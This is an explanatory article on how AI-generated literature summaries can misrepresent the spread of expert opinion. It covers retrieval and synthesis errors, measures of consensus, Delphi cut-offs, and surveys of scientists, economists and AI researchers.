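# How AI-Generated Research Summaries Represent Disagreement Among Experts

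## Expert disagreement and the systems that summarise it

Experts in most fields disagree about something, and outsiders usually learn of the disagreement from summaries rather than the original research. These summaries used to be textbook chapters, review articles or newspaper pieces. Increasingly, they are a few paragraphs written by a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to answer almost any question. A doctor may ask one whether a drug helps, or a civil servant may ask whether a minimum wage reduces employment. Each sentence of the answer can be accurate, yet the answer as a whole can give the wrong impression of how far the experts agree.

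The spread of views on a question is how the relevant experts are distributed across the possible answers, including experts with no opinion. The shape of a disagreement consists of the features of that spread that matter to a reader: its centre, its width, the number of camps, the views in its tails and the reasons for each position. Consensus is a high degree of agreement among the relevant experts on a stated claim. The term means little unless the claim, the population of experts and the threshold for agreement are specified. For example, the same experts can be nearly unanimous that a gas warms the planet but disagree widely about how much.

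Many scientists now use these systems. Springer Nature (2026), in *Early-career researchers lead shift towards AI-first discovery in research workflows*, reported a March 2026 survey of 10,480 researchers, nearly half of whom frequently used AI for "information gathering and editing". That category covers both searching the literature and editing prose, so the share for literature work alone is probably lower. General-purpose models made up 75.9% of the tools that respondents mentioned, well ahead of products made for searching papers. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million scientific messages from 1,819 academics and found that reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's messages. All of these academics had enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for researchers, so they may not be typical of their colleagues.

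### One hundred experts and three summaries

The following example is invented. One hundred experts rate a claim from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), with this result:

| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of experts | 30 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 45 |

Here are three summaries of it:

- A: "Most experts agree."
- B: "Experts are moderately favourable."
- C: "Experts are divided: just over half agree, and three in ten strongly disagree."

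All three have some warrant in the numbers. Summary A is literally true, because 55 of the hundred chose 4 or 5. But a reader of A cannot tell 55 from 95, and will hardly guess that 40 experts disagree, 30 of them strongly. Summary B rests on the average rating, which is 3.3, a little above the midpoint. It would suit a room full of people with mild opinions. In this room only 15 people chose 3 or 4, while 75 chose one of the two ends of the scale, and nobody who read B would suspect a quarrel. Summary C costs ten more words than A, and a reader could roughly redraw the table from it. Even so it leaves out the ten who disagree mildly, the five in the middle and every reason that anybody had. (Measures of agreement, which boil such a table down to one number, lose information too.)

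Most errors in summaries like these are of four kinds. Omission leaves out a position found in the sources or held by the experts, or the evidence for it. Averaging replaces several distinct positions with one intermediate position, as B does. Majority framing, as in A, reports the most common position as the answer without describing the other positions or how common they are. Overstated certainty uses firmer wording than the sources warrant, as when "three small trials found a benefit" becomes "the treatment works". A summary can also err in the opposite direction through false balance, which presents positions as similarly well supported when they are not. For example, "experts are divided" would be false balance if 97 of the hundred experts had agreed.

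### Kinds of system

The simplest arrangement is a chatbot to which the user gives the papers. Google's NotebookLM works this way, answering from the documents that a user uploads. Here a person has already decided which papers count, and whatever that person did not know about stays out. (A chatbot with no papers at all falls back on what it retained from training, and the user cannot see which sources lie behind the answer.)

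In retrieval-augmented generation, software chooses the documents. A typical system stores papers as short passages. When a user asks a question, a search program scores the passages by how closely they match it and passes the top few to a language model, which writes an answer from them with citations. *OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a system of this kind for scientific literature. The model doesn't receive lower-ranked passages, so if one school of thought phrases things the way the questioner does, its papers may supply every passage the model receives.

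A deep research system repeats the search many times. It drafts a plan, looks things up, reads, changes its queries based on what it has read, and writes a long report with citations. ChatGPT and Gemini both offer such a mode. A coding agent, an AI program that runs on the user's computer with access to files and a browser, can do much the same job, but it can also use the user's library logins.

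Some literature search tools represent disagreement by tallying studies. The best-known, Consensus, displays a count of papers, despite its name. According to the UBC Wiki, it ranks search results by citation count, recency and journal impact. A language model then sorts the papers into "yes", "possibly", "mixed" and "no", and a display called the Consensus Meter shows the share in each category. In an example from SMU Libraries about whether chess training improves children's performance at school, the tool classified seven studies as "yes" (41%), two as "possibly", four as "mixed" and four as "no".

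Such a display shows the minority view, which summary A did not, but it cannot show how strong each paper's evidence is. In another search that SMU Libraries describe, the tool counted sixteen papers as "yes" and one as "mixed". Only three of the sixteen were randomised controlled trials, in which chance decides who gets the treatment. The tool also reports study designs, but Tay points out in *A 2025 Deep Dive of Consensus* that a language model assigns those labels too and can get them wrong.

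### Where disagreement gets lost

All of these systems follow some version of the same four steps. They retrieve the documents to be summarised, extract each document's findings or arguments, combine these into an overall picture, and put that picture into words. A position lost at one step rarely reappears at a later one.

The most complete test of the whole chain comes from meteorology. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI tools against a published human review of the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern associated with severe storms in western Europe. That review had identified 102 articles using the term, so the team knew exactly what a perfect search would return. The best tool found 42 of them, and all five together found 57.

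Much of this shortfall was due to restricted access. When the team signed in to a university library, one coding agent went from 42 articles to 82 and another from 15 to 79. One publisher's website blocked an agent's automated requests even for free articles. The tools also found 78% of the articles from 2020 onwards, but only 48% of those from 1995 to 2019. These factors are unrelated to a paper's merits, but they can still bias a summary. If the critics of an idea wrote mainly in the 1990s, in paywalled journals, a tool working on the open web will tend to miss their work.

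Searches also differ for reasons other than access. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (2026) compared literature searches by human experts and by AI for eight research projects. Both found many relevant references, with essentially no overlap. The AI searches stayed close to each project's keywords, while the experts' searches extended to neighbouring fields and more fundamental papers.

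An experiment on food systems shows most clearly how much the selection of papers affects the finished review. In *Writing literature reviews with AI*, Lahlou, Gouttebroze and colleagues (2026) had one language model write two reviews with the same prompt, one from papers the model picked and one from papers the researchers picked. Both selections came from the same pool of 280 papers, but they overlapped by only 20%. The review from the model's selection was mainstream, technocratic and politically neutral. The review from the human selection, which included more work from outside the dominant Western research community, was critical and attentive to power. Nobody had asked for either slant. Lahlou and colleagues think that language models tend towards the mainstream because of their statistical nature. The low overlap does not establish that by itself, and the comparison is a qualitative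 reading of one topic. Still, someone who read only one of the reviews would have had no sign that the other was possible.

Extraction is in one sense easier. Al Kalbani and colleagues gave three tools the full text of all 102 articles and asked for a table with one row per article. Two of the tools copied every supporting quotation word for word, and the third altered seven of its 101. The tools were much worse at distinguishing the 18 articles that discuss the Spanish plume in substance from the 84 that mention it in passing. All three recognised the 18, but they also classed between 40% and 79% of the passing mentions as substantial. A reader who relied on the table with the 79% error rate would think that 84 articles, rather than 18, had examined the subject in depth. This seriously distorts how much agreement there appears to be, since a passing mention usually repeats what others have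 said and adds no independent support.

The usual safeguards do not prevent these errors. TMC Library, in a guide to Consensus, distinguishes fake sources, wrong facts from the model's memory and misreadings of real sources. It holds that only misreadings are possible in a tool that summarises papers it has fetched. This slightly overstates the reliability of such tools. NotebookLM, working from the uploaded articles, attributed to one of them a sentence that comes from a referee's comment on the manuscript. But misreading is still the right error to worry about, since Al Kalbani and colleagues found no invented references in the searches they scored or in the reviews that followed.

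In the combination step, the same three tools each wrote a synthesis of the 102 articles. One cited only 27 of the articles it was given and left out five of the eighteen substantial ones. Another cited 79, including all eighteen, but readers would have to work out for themselves which ones matter. Two experts scored the syntheses without knowing which tool had written each. They judged them largely accurate, but one called them "just a summary without any insights". The prompt explicitly asked for a discussion of disagreements and unsupported assumptions, so the experiment does not show whether the tools would have raised these unasked. Each tool also had only one attempt, on one topic.

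The instructions failed most plainly on wording. The prompt barred the tools from describing anything as consensus unless the sources demonstrated it, but one synthesis used the phrase "absolute consensus" in its section on areas of agreement. One of the experts remarked that all three tools used unusually confident language in that section.

### Opinion, literature and evidence

A sentence such as "there is strong support for the claim" can mean that most experts believe it, that most papers conclude in its favour, or that the evidence bears it out. Each of these has to be checked differently. The first requires asking experts, and the second requires reading the papers. The third requires somebody to judge how good the studies are, for instance in a systematic review, which finds, appraises and combines all the studies on a question by a method fixed in advance.

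The share of papers supporting a claim can differ from the share of experts who accept it, because some experts publish more than others. Suppose that in the invented example each of the 45 experts who strongly agree has written two papers defending the claim, while the 30 who strongly disagree lost interest years ago and now write about other subjects. A search would then return at least 90 papers in favour and perhaps a handful against. Even if a tool summarised those papers perfectly, its reader would not learn that 40 out of 100 experts reject the claim.

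The literature on the Spanish plume is a poor guide to what the plume is. The original description, from 1968, defines it as warm, dry air above a moist layer. Several later articles call the plume itself warm and moist, and one of the AI syntheses repeated this. The later articles contradict a definition rather than a measurement, but in either case a summary that is faithful to the papers passes on their mistakes, and a mistake that appears in several papers looks like a finding that several teams have confirmed.

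Expert opinion can differ from the evidence even when everyone has the same material. The two experts who scored the syntheses read identical texts, yet they gave the same score only 24% of the time and ranked different tools first. A report of expert opinion would have to include that disagreement. One of the experts also checked the articles to see whether the tools had quoted them correctly, which is a matter of evidence rather than opinion. The two direct quotations in NotebookLM's synthesis were both wrong, although the same expert had ranked it second of the three.

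## Describing the spread of views: camps, tails and degrees of agreement

A summary can get some features of a disagreement right and others wrong, so it helps to consider them one at a time. The example is again the invented table of one hundred experts, with 30, 10, 5, 10 and 45 at ratings 1 to 5.

### The features one by one

Even the centre of this table can be described in more than one way. The mean rating is 3.3, the median (the middle rating when all hundred are put in order) is 4, and the most common rating is 5. One writer could report lukewarm support and another strong support, each with a correct statistic. The mean is also questionable because the scale is ordinal, meaning that its categories have an order but no fixed distances between them. Calculating a mean treats the step from "strongly disagree" to "disagree" as equal to the step from the midpoint to "agree".

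Width is how far apart the experts are. A common measure is the interquartile range, which is the rating three-quarters of the way up the ordered list minus the rating a quarter of the way up. Here that is 5 − 1 = 4, the whole scale. Because the measure depends on only two ratings, it can miss a large minority. If 76 experts strongly agreed and 24 strongly disagreed, the interquartile range would be zero.

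A camp is a group whose ratings are close together and apart from everyone else's. The example has two camps, at opposite ends of the scale, with few people in between. A wide spread of ratings is not enough to show that camps exist, since a hundred experts spread evenly over the five ratings would also disagree widely but would form no camps.

The tails are the small groups at the far ends of the range of views. Suppose 97 experts strongly agree with a claim and three strongly disagree. On a five-point scale, the median is 5 and the mean is 4.88, so the three have almost no effect on either. Whether they matter depends on who they are and what they know, which a rating does not record. The scale also hides differences within the tails, because "strongly disagree" covers both experts who find the claim improbable and those who find it absurd.

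Abstentions are hard to interpret. Rulkens, Peels and colleagues (2024), in *Expert Consensus Methods In The Humanities*, point out that a group can agree in believing a claim, disbelieving it or suspending judgment. If 90 of 100 experts think the evidence does not settle a question, that is a consensus. But on a chart, those 90 may look the same as people who chose the midpoint because they have a mild view or had never thought about the question, and a blank answer is even less informative.

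A table of ratings doesn't show the reasons behind them. As Flater (2024) observes in *Measuring social consensus*, an accurately recorded vote shows how someone voted but not why. Surveys often have a box for comments, but when Schifano and Niederberger (2025) reviewed 287 expert polls in *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus*, they found that 62% did not report how the open-ended answers were analysed.

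### Facts, definitions, methods and values

Experts can disagree about what is true, what a word means, how to find something out, or what matters. Policy questions usually involve all four kinds of disagreement. One example is the proposal, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, to give "immunity certificates" to people who had recovered from the disease. Aranzales, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *Scientists have favorable opinions on immunity certificates but raise concerns*, surveyed 12,738 scientists about it in May and June 2020, before any vaccine was available.

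One dispute was about a fact, how well antibodies protect people. The World Health Organization said in April 2020 that there was too little evidence on this to guarantee that a certificate would be accurate. Another possible dispute was about definitions. The survey described certificates for people who had recovered, but Israel's later "Green Pass" also covered vaccinated people, so two experts could give opposite answers about "immunity certificates" because they were thinking of different schemes.

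The economist Kip Viscusi had estimated that every $100 million of lost income causes one additional death, which puts the economic and medical costs of a lockdown in the same unit. An expert could accept all the underlying data and still reject that conversion, and this would be a disagreement about method. Values came in with the question of whether certificates were fair to people without immunity. Some critics objected to the individualism behind the idea. Its defenders replied that immune people should get their liberties back because they no longer threatened anyone. (That reply has a factual premise too, which shows how hard it is to keep the four kinds apart.)

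Aranzales and colleagues handled the mixture well. They described the certificates and asked respondents to suppose that recovered people were likely to be immune for a time, which set aside one factual dispute. They then asked four separate questions. About half of the scientists (50.2%) agreed that certificates would be good for public health, and 19.1% disagreed. For the economy, 54.4% agreed and 15.4% disagreed. But 36.5% thought certificates unfair to people without immunity. "Half of scientists support immunity certificates" would be a poor summary, because many respondents evidently saw both a benefit and an injustice.

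Political views also mattered more for some questions than for others. Each step to the right on the survey's political scale went with 13% higher odds of a more favourable answer on fairness, but only about 4% higher odds on public health and the economy. This pattern would be expected if the fairness question was mainly about values. The distinction matters to readers because a new study of antibodies might settle the medical disagreement without resolving the moral one.

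### Scoring agreement with a formula

Researchers often want a single number for how far a group agrees. One widely used formula takes its name from William Tastle and Mark Wierman. Tastle and Tastle (2006), in *Extending the Consensus Measure*, give it as

1 + Σ pᵢ log₂(1 − |Xᵢ − μ| / d)

Here pᵢ is the share of people who chose category Xᵢ, μ is the mean rating, and d is the width of the scale, which is 4 for ratings from 1 to 5. For each category, the formula takes the distance from the mean as a fraction of the scale, subtracts it from 1 and takes the logarithm to base 2. The result is zero for a category exactly at the mean and increasingly negative further out. Each category then counts in proportion to the number of people in it. In the running example the calculation goes as follows:

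| Rating | Share | Distance from 3.3 | Logarithm | Share × logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 2.3 | −1.234 | −0.370 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 1.3 | −0.567 | −0.057 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.3 | −0.112 | −0.006 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.7 | −0.278 | −0.028 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 1.7 | −0.798 | −0.359 |

The last column adds up to −0.82, so the score is 0.18. The two camps at the ends account for nearly all of the loss.

A score of 1 means that everyone chose the same category, and 0 means that half the group sits at each extreme. An even spread over five categories scores about 0.43. The running example scores well below that. Two opposed camps are further from consensus by this measure than a group scattered at random.

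These reference points are easy to get wrong. Aranzales and colleagues reported scores of 0.606 for the economy, 0.578 for public health, 0.538 for inequality and 0.535 for fairness. One of their captions describes a score of zero as an even spread, but their methods section correctly describes it as a split between the extremes. An even spread on their seven-point scale would score about 0.47, so the answers on fairness were only slightly more concentrated than an even spread. A reader who relied on the caption would think those answers were more than halfway from an even spread to unanimity.

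An older measure, Shannon entropy, is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. It is zero when everyone chooses the same category and rises as people spread over more of them. Tastle and Tastle explain that it suits rating scales badly because it uses each category's share but not its position, so rearranging the same shares among the categories gives the same result. The table below compares the two measures for six groups of 100 experts.

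| Experts choosing 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Mean | Entropy | Tastle–Wierman |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30, 10, 5, 10, 45 | 3.3 | 1.92 | 0.18 |
| 5, 10, 45, 30, 10 | 3.3 | 1.92 | 0.67 |
| 50, 0, 0, 0, 50 | 3.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0, 0, 50, 50, 0 | 3.5 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| 3, 0, 0, 0, 97 | 4.9 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 3.0 | 2.32 | 0.43 |

The top row is the running example, and the row below it contains the same five numbers in a different order. Most experts in the second row are at or just above the midpoint, and they barely disagree. The two rows have the same mean and entropy, and only the Tastle–Wierman score differs. That score also distinguishes a group split between 3 and 4 from one split between 1 and 5, which entropy does not.

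### Why one number is not enough

The Tastle–Wierman score can also fail to distinguish quite different groups, such as the two in the table that score 0.81. In one, half the experts are neutral and half mildly agree. In the other, 97 strongly agree and three strongly disagree. The three dissenters lower the score so much because the logarithm becomes very negative for people far from the mean.

A different index distinguishes these two groups. *An ordinal measure of interrater absolute agreement* (2019) uses the Leti index, 2 Σ Fₖ(1 − Fₖ), where Fₖ is the share of people at or below category k and the sum leaves out the top category. The index doesn't use a mean, so it doesn't depend on the distances between categories. Divided by its maximum, it runs from 0 for unanimity to 1 for a split between the extremes. The group split between 3 and 4 scores 0.25, and the group with three dissenters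 scores 0.12.

But switching to another index only changes which groups look alike. Five shares that add up to 100% contain four independent numbers, and any single score reduces them to one. *A new metric of consensus for Likert scales* (2018) instead treats a set of answers as a point in a many-sided solid with one corner for each category. Even 100 people can distribute themselves over five categories in 4,598,126 ways, according to *Minimal Effort to Consensus (MEC) polarization measure* (Aranda, Díaz and colleagues, 2026). A score between 0 and 1 with two decimal places has 101 possible values, so on average more than 45,000 distributions share each one. The score also omits the direction of agreement, since a group that unanimously rejects a claim gets the same score as one that unanimously accepts it.

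These scores are particularly weak at detecting camps. Suppose 60 experts reject a claim by rating it 1, while 20 rate it 3 and 20 rate it 5. The last two groups then discuss the claim and all settle on 4. The mean stays at 2.2, but the Tastle–Wierman score rises from 0.28 to 0.35, which indicates more agreement. In one sense that is right, because nobody now holds the most favourable view. But the 60 now face a single opposing camp twice the size of either earlier group, and many observers would call that field more polarised.

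Aranda and colleagues propose a measure that can detect the change. Its simplest version counts the fewest total steps along the scale that would bring everyone to a single rating. In the running example, everyone would move to 4, which takes 160 steps, against a maximum of 200 for a group divided between the extremes. This version does not detect the merger, because the total is 120 steps both before and after. Squaring each group's size before multiplying it by the distance, however, doubles the total from 2,400 to 4,800.

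To test the measures, Aranda and colleagues used an earlier study in which 60 researchers on polarisation had rated 15 invented distributions from 0 to 100. A version with squared group sizes had a correlation of about 0.89 with the researchers' rankings, where 1 is perfect agreement. The simple count of steps reached 0.77. An established measure by Esteban and Ray, which adds up the antagonism between every pair of groups, also reached 0.89. The new measure's result is somewhat inflated because Aranda and colleagues chose its settings to best fit these same 15 distributions. They also scored every possible distribution of 100 people over five categories. The Tastle–Wierman measure ranked these distributions in nearly the same order as the variance, a standard measure of width, so it is best read as a measure of width too.

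The obvious remedy for a five-point scale is to print all five percentages. This takes less space than explaining an index, and readers can use the percentages to calculate whichever score they want.

### Cut-offs and the Delphi method

In medicine, much of what summaries report as expert consensus comes from Delphi studies. In a Delphi study, researchers poll a panel of experts anonymously, show them how the group answered, and poll them again, usually for two or three rounds. They then apply a rule to decide which statements have reached consensus. In 81% of the studies that Schifano and Niederberger reviewed, the rule was a minimum percentage of agreement. The most common cut-off was 70% (87 studies), followed by 80% (67) and 75% (49), and cut-offs ranged from 40% to 100%.

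Flater notes that a cut-off rule turns a proportion into either "consensus" or "no consensus". With a 70% cut-off, 71% agreement gets the same label as 100%, and 69% gets the same label as an even split.

In a Spanish study of fertility treatment, a difference of one specialist separated a statement that reached consensus from one that did not. Lobo, Álvaro and colleagues (2025), in *Management of LH/FSH deficiency among assisted reproduction specialists in Spain*, required more than 70% of the panel to agree, and 42 specialists answered the second round. The statement that a combined hormone treatment improves pregnancy and birth rates in older patients fell short, with 29 specialists agreeing (69.0%). A statement about using a particular classification to tailor treatment for patients with a poor prognosis passed with 30 (71.4%).

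The effect of a cut-off also depends on the rating scale. In *Comparison of different rating scales for the use in Delphi studies*, Lange, Kopkow and colleagues (2020) asked 87 patients awaiting knee replacements to rate 19 possible goals of the operation. The raters were not experts, but each rated every goal on three scales in the same questionnaire, which made the comparison unusually clean. The table gives the number of goals that reached consensus as a "main goal" at each cut-off.

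| Cut-off | Three-point scale | Five-point scale | Nine-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 16 | 14 | 18 |
| 70% | 15 | 9 | 16 |
| 75% | 14 | 6 | 15 |
| 80% | 11 | 1 | 15 |
| 90% | 4 | 0 | 11 |

On the five-point scale, raising the cut-off from 70% to 80% reduces the number of goals with consensus from nine to one. At 75%, the same patients agree on six goals on the five-point scale and fifteen on the nine-point scale. Much of the difference between the scales probably comes from how the researchers merged the categories. A rating of 7, 8 or 9 counted as a main goal on the nine-point scale, but only "very important" counted on the five-point scale, not "somewhat important". Quality of life, for instance, got 97.7% on the nine-point scale and 73.6% on the five-point one. When the patients filled in the questionnaire again within two weeks, the number of goals above 70% on the five-point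 scale rose from nine to thirteen.

Merging matters just as much on the usual scale of agreement. Suppose 30 experts strongly agree with a statement, 45 agree and 25 do neither. Researchers who add the two kinds of agreement together get 75% and declare a consensus under the 70% rule, while those who count only "strongly agree" get 30%. Schifano and Niederberger found that 45% of studies added up adjacent points on the scale, while 14% required agreement on a single point.

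How abstentions are counted can also change the result. Suppose 62 experts agree, 18 disagree and 20 have no opinion. Agreement is 62% among the whole panel but 77.5% among those who took a side. Flater notes that counting abstainers in the total gives an abstention the same effect as a vote against.

Some consensus rules take more of the spread into account. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) describes a Delphi study that declared consensus when the interquartile range was at most one point, and only then used the median to determine whether the panel agreed, disagreed or was uncertain. *Vietnamese Consensus on the Structure and Content of Asthma Action Plan* requires more than 80% to agree and fewer than 10% to disagree strongly, so a small tail of strong disagreement can prevent consensus.

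These rules can contradict the ordinary percentage rule in either direction. If 72 experts strongly agree and 28 strongly disagree, the panel meets the 70% rule for consensus, but its interquartile range is 4 and its Tastle–Wierman score is 0.14, lower than in the running example. If half the panel chooses 3 and half chooses 4, it fails the 70% rule but meets the interquartile rule.

Because there are so many rules for defining consensus, researchers who choose one after seeing the answers can largely determine the conclusion. *An introduction to Delphi studies and consensus methods for genetic counselors* reports this criticism from Grant and colleagues, who want researchers to register their analysis plans beforehand. *Delphi Technique in Health Sciences*, which compares earlier reviews of the method, cites one in which 88.9% of studies had defined consensus in advance and three in which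 fewer than half had.

The repeated rounds can also produce some of the agreement that the study then measures. Schifano and Niederberger describe an experiment in which participants were more likely to move towards the group's opinion when the feedback showed more than 75% agreement. These participants may have found the majority's arguments convincing, or may simply have gone along with the majority. The synthetic data study tried to limit pressure to conform by ending the polling once answers stopped changing, even if the panel was still divided.

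*Assessing Intellectual Disability in Culturally and Linguistically Diverse Adults* reports unresolved statements as areas of divergence instead of dropping them. It also uses an 85% cut-off, so a statement with 80% agreement in the final round would count as divergence there but as consensus in the Spanish fertility study. A summary that took only these labels from two such studies would report a conflict between panels that had answered the same way.

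## Finding out what experts think: surveys and counts of papers

Checking whether a summary conveys the spread of expert views on a question requires a record of that spread. The invented example had a table of one hundred ratings, but real fields seldom have such a record. Researchers can make one by surveying experts or by counting how many of their papers support each view. A survey misses experts who don't reply, and its result depends on who counts as an expert and how the question is worded. A count of papers misses experts who haven't published on the subject and gives extra weight to those who publish a lot.

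Bartonova (2012) recalls in *How can scientists bring research to use* that members of a European project on health and the environment considered writing a series of reviews, but decided that these would only add one more piece of evidence. Instead, they wrote short initial assessments and asked outside experts how confident they were, from 1 to 5, in what science could establish on each point. Average confidence was lower for brominated flame retardants than for any other topic, but on most questions the experts agreed fairly closely that science did not know much. A count of papers would probably have missed this agreement, since few people publish a paper to report that they don't know the answer.

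### A ten-second survey of scientists

*Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion* (Vickers, Adamo and colleagues, 2024) describes a survey designed to be repeated quickly on almost any scientific question. In June 2023 a group of 30 philosophers and social scientists emailed 20,085 scientists at 30 institutions in 12 countries. Nearly every invitation came from someone at the scientist's own institution. The survey asked scientists to rate a single statement, that science has put it "beyond reasonable doubt" that a virus causes COVID-19, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

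The team chose an uncontroversial statement to learn what a firm consensus looks like when measured this way. They received 6,807 answers, a response rate of 33.9%. This is high for such surveys; the comparable ones that Vickers and colleagues list had rates between 7% and 25%. Of the respondents, 93.2% agreed or strongly agreed with the statement.

The 7% of scientists who did not agree don't necessarily doubt the virus. Some chose the neutral option, which can be a way of not answering. Others may believe, like the philosopher Karl Popper, that science never puts anything beyond doubt. One participant explained that a virus triggers the disease but that lifestyle and other illnesses also cause it. Vickers and colleagues also mention contrarians and people who click without reading. Lack of expertise explains little, because 93.5% of physicists agreed, slightly above the average.

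Wording seems to have mattered a great deal in Argentina. At CONICET, the country's leading public research institution, only 78% agreed. Six months later the team emailed 577 scientists there with a new statement in Spanish, which translates as "Scientific evidence shows us that COVID-19 is caused by a virus." Of the 143 who replied, 142 agreed and one was neutral. Vickers and colleagues suggest that "beyond reasonable doubt" is an awkward phrase for Argentine scientists. Many of them have also taken courses in the philosophy of science, and the original invitation came from a philosopher, so they may have thought they were being tested on philosophical subtleties. The new statement is also arguably easier to accept. A change of mind about viruses is unlikely to explain a rise of 21 percentage points in six months.

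The two-thirds who never replied are a bigger source of uncertainty. Halfway through the survey, agreement stood at 95.2% of 4,505 respondents. Among the 2,302 who answered later, it works out at about 89%. A survey of astrobiologists by the same method showed a smaller decline, from 88.8% after three days to 86.5% at the end. People who answer late may resemble those who never answer more than prompt respondents do. If the non-respondents agreed at the late rate, the figure for everyone invited would be about 91%. Without an assumption about the non-respondents, it could be anywhere between 32% and 98%, though the lower end is implausible. The published margin of error, 0.6 points either way, covers only random sampling error.

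Vickers and colleagues conclude that a percentage like this means little by itself. An analyst can leave out the neutral votes, give the "strongly" answers double weight, do both, or do neither, so the same data yield four different scores. They propose using the result as a baseline. If a later survey with the same method and demanding phrase found 93% agreement about the causes of climate change, that would count as a solid consensus. The comparison works only if the noise is similar from one question to the next, and the result from Argentina suggests it may vary a lot.

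They also defend asking scientists in general, arguing that a small group of specialists can be self-selected or an echo chamber. This choice did little harm when the question was the cause of a famous pandemic, but most biologists would have no useful opinion on a technical question in physics. The method can be narrowed to one field, as it was for the astrobiologists. It can also now draw on more people, because more than 80 institutions have provisionally agreed to take part in the network, now called C-SCOPE, for 2024–27.

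### Panels of economists

Economics has standing panels for policy questions. The Clark Center at the University of Chicago regularly polls more than 80 economists, mostly senior academics it has invited, for its *US Economic Experts Panel* and the European counterpart. The same people answer repeatedly, so non-response is a smaller problem than in a mass survey. The choice of whom to ask matters more, because the organisers select the panel members themselves.

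Panelists report how strongly they agree or disagree with a statement and with what degree of confidence, on a scale from 1 to 10. The centre publishes the plain shares and also the shares weighted by confidence. The weighting can change which side appears to be ahead. Suppose that 20 of 40 economists agree with a confidence of 4, ten are uncertain with a confidence of 3, and ten disagree with a confidence of 9:

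| | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain share | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Weighted by confidence | 40% | 15% | 45% |

The weighted figures are more informative if the ten dissenters are specialists in the subject and the others are guessing, and less informative if the dissenters are simply confident people. Readers can check this a little because the votes are signed. Each panelist's page, such as the Clark Center's *Chad Syverson*, shows the economist's vote and confidence beside the panel's medians. Some votes also have a comment, which can give reasons that a table of ratings leaves out. On one question about AI, for example, Syverson wrote that the effect could happen in theory but that early studies showed no sign of it.

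Since September 2022 the polls have used only two words for the size of an effect. A "substantial" effect is large enough to matter for the behaviour in question, while a "measurable" one has a clear direction, whether or not it is substantial. These definitions reduce some confusion, but a vote against a statement can still mean several things. In one poll, economists voted on whether capping annual rent increases at 5% would make middle-income Americans substantially better off. Those who disagreed might have expected a small gain, no change or a loss. Even if the vote against had been unanimous, it would not have justified reporting that "economists say rent caps would hurt the middle class".

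Reports of these polls can also draw broader conclusions than the question supports. *Divergent*, published by the investment newsletter robeco in February 2026, described economists as fairly sanguine about AI. Its evidence was a Clark Center poll in which nearly 60% expected AI to have a negligible effect on the neutral real interest rate, the rate that neither stimulates nor slows the economy. An economist could expect that and still expect AI to eliminate many jobs.

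### AI researchers on the risk of extinction

The choice of average matters even more when a survey asks for a probability than when it uses a five-point scale. In October 2023, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) surveyed 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues. The results appeared in a journal in October 2025, and other researchers still use them as the main record of the field's views on extreme risk. One question asked for the probability that AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Among the 1,321 people who received this version of the question, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

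The median of 5% and the mean of 16.2% are both correct. Half of the researchers answered 5% or less, so the other half must have averaged at least 27% for the mean to be that high. The middle 90% of the answers ran from 0% to 70%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026). A summary could cite this survey for a risk of either 5% or 16%, but neither figure alone shows that some respondents see no risk while others think disaster more likely than not.

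Kauk then compared the survey results with AI systems' answers by putting the same question to 241 language models in November 2026. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. The researchers' answers varied five times as much. Someone who consulted several chatbots could easily conclude that informed opinion had settled near 10%. Kauk asked the models for their own estimates rather than for a summary of expert opinion, so strictly speaking they did not misreport anyone's views. But 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources, and he thinks it plausible that the answers reflect an average of what people have written.

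Small changes in wording moved the researchers' answers in ways that are hard to justify. Another group answered a question about extinction or disempowerment caused specifically by human inability to control AI. That is one way AI could cause extinction, so it cannot be more probable than extinction from AI in general. Yet 51% of this group gave it at least a 10% chance, compared with 47% of those who answered the general question. The gap is small and may be due to chance, but the narrower question should have produced the lower figure. A further question asked everyone to divide 100% among five possible long-run outcomes of advanced AI. The median for "extremely bad" outcomes was again 5%, but the mean was only 9%, perhaps because having to leave room for the other four outcomes restrained the highest answers.

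The effect was much larger for questions about timing. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation. Although the two achievements sound nearly the same, the combined forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations.

The survey's response rate was 15%, so the opinions of the other 85% are unknown. The most detailed defence of the survey is in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, by the survey's lead, who has a stake in the matter. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. The organisers paid participants, and 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people left when extinction came up. The best evidence is that respondents who had thought little or very little about the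 social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, so enthusiasts for the subject did not produce that figure.

This argument works better for the median than for the mean. Grace and colleagues found that people who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes, and having too many such people among the respondents could raise the mean without changing the median. The argument also barely covers researchers who ignore the email because they find the subject silly. AI Impacts mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that opinions of some kind might explain about 10% of refusals, and considers even that unlikely. A bigger sample would not by itself solve these problems. A 2025 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues was 53% larger, but its response rate was 4%.

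Who gets the question matters more than any of this:

| Group | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 88 superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment, no date | 5% |
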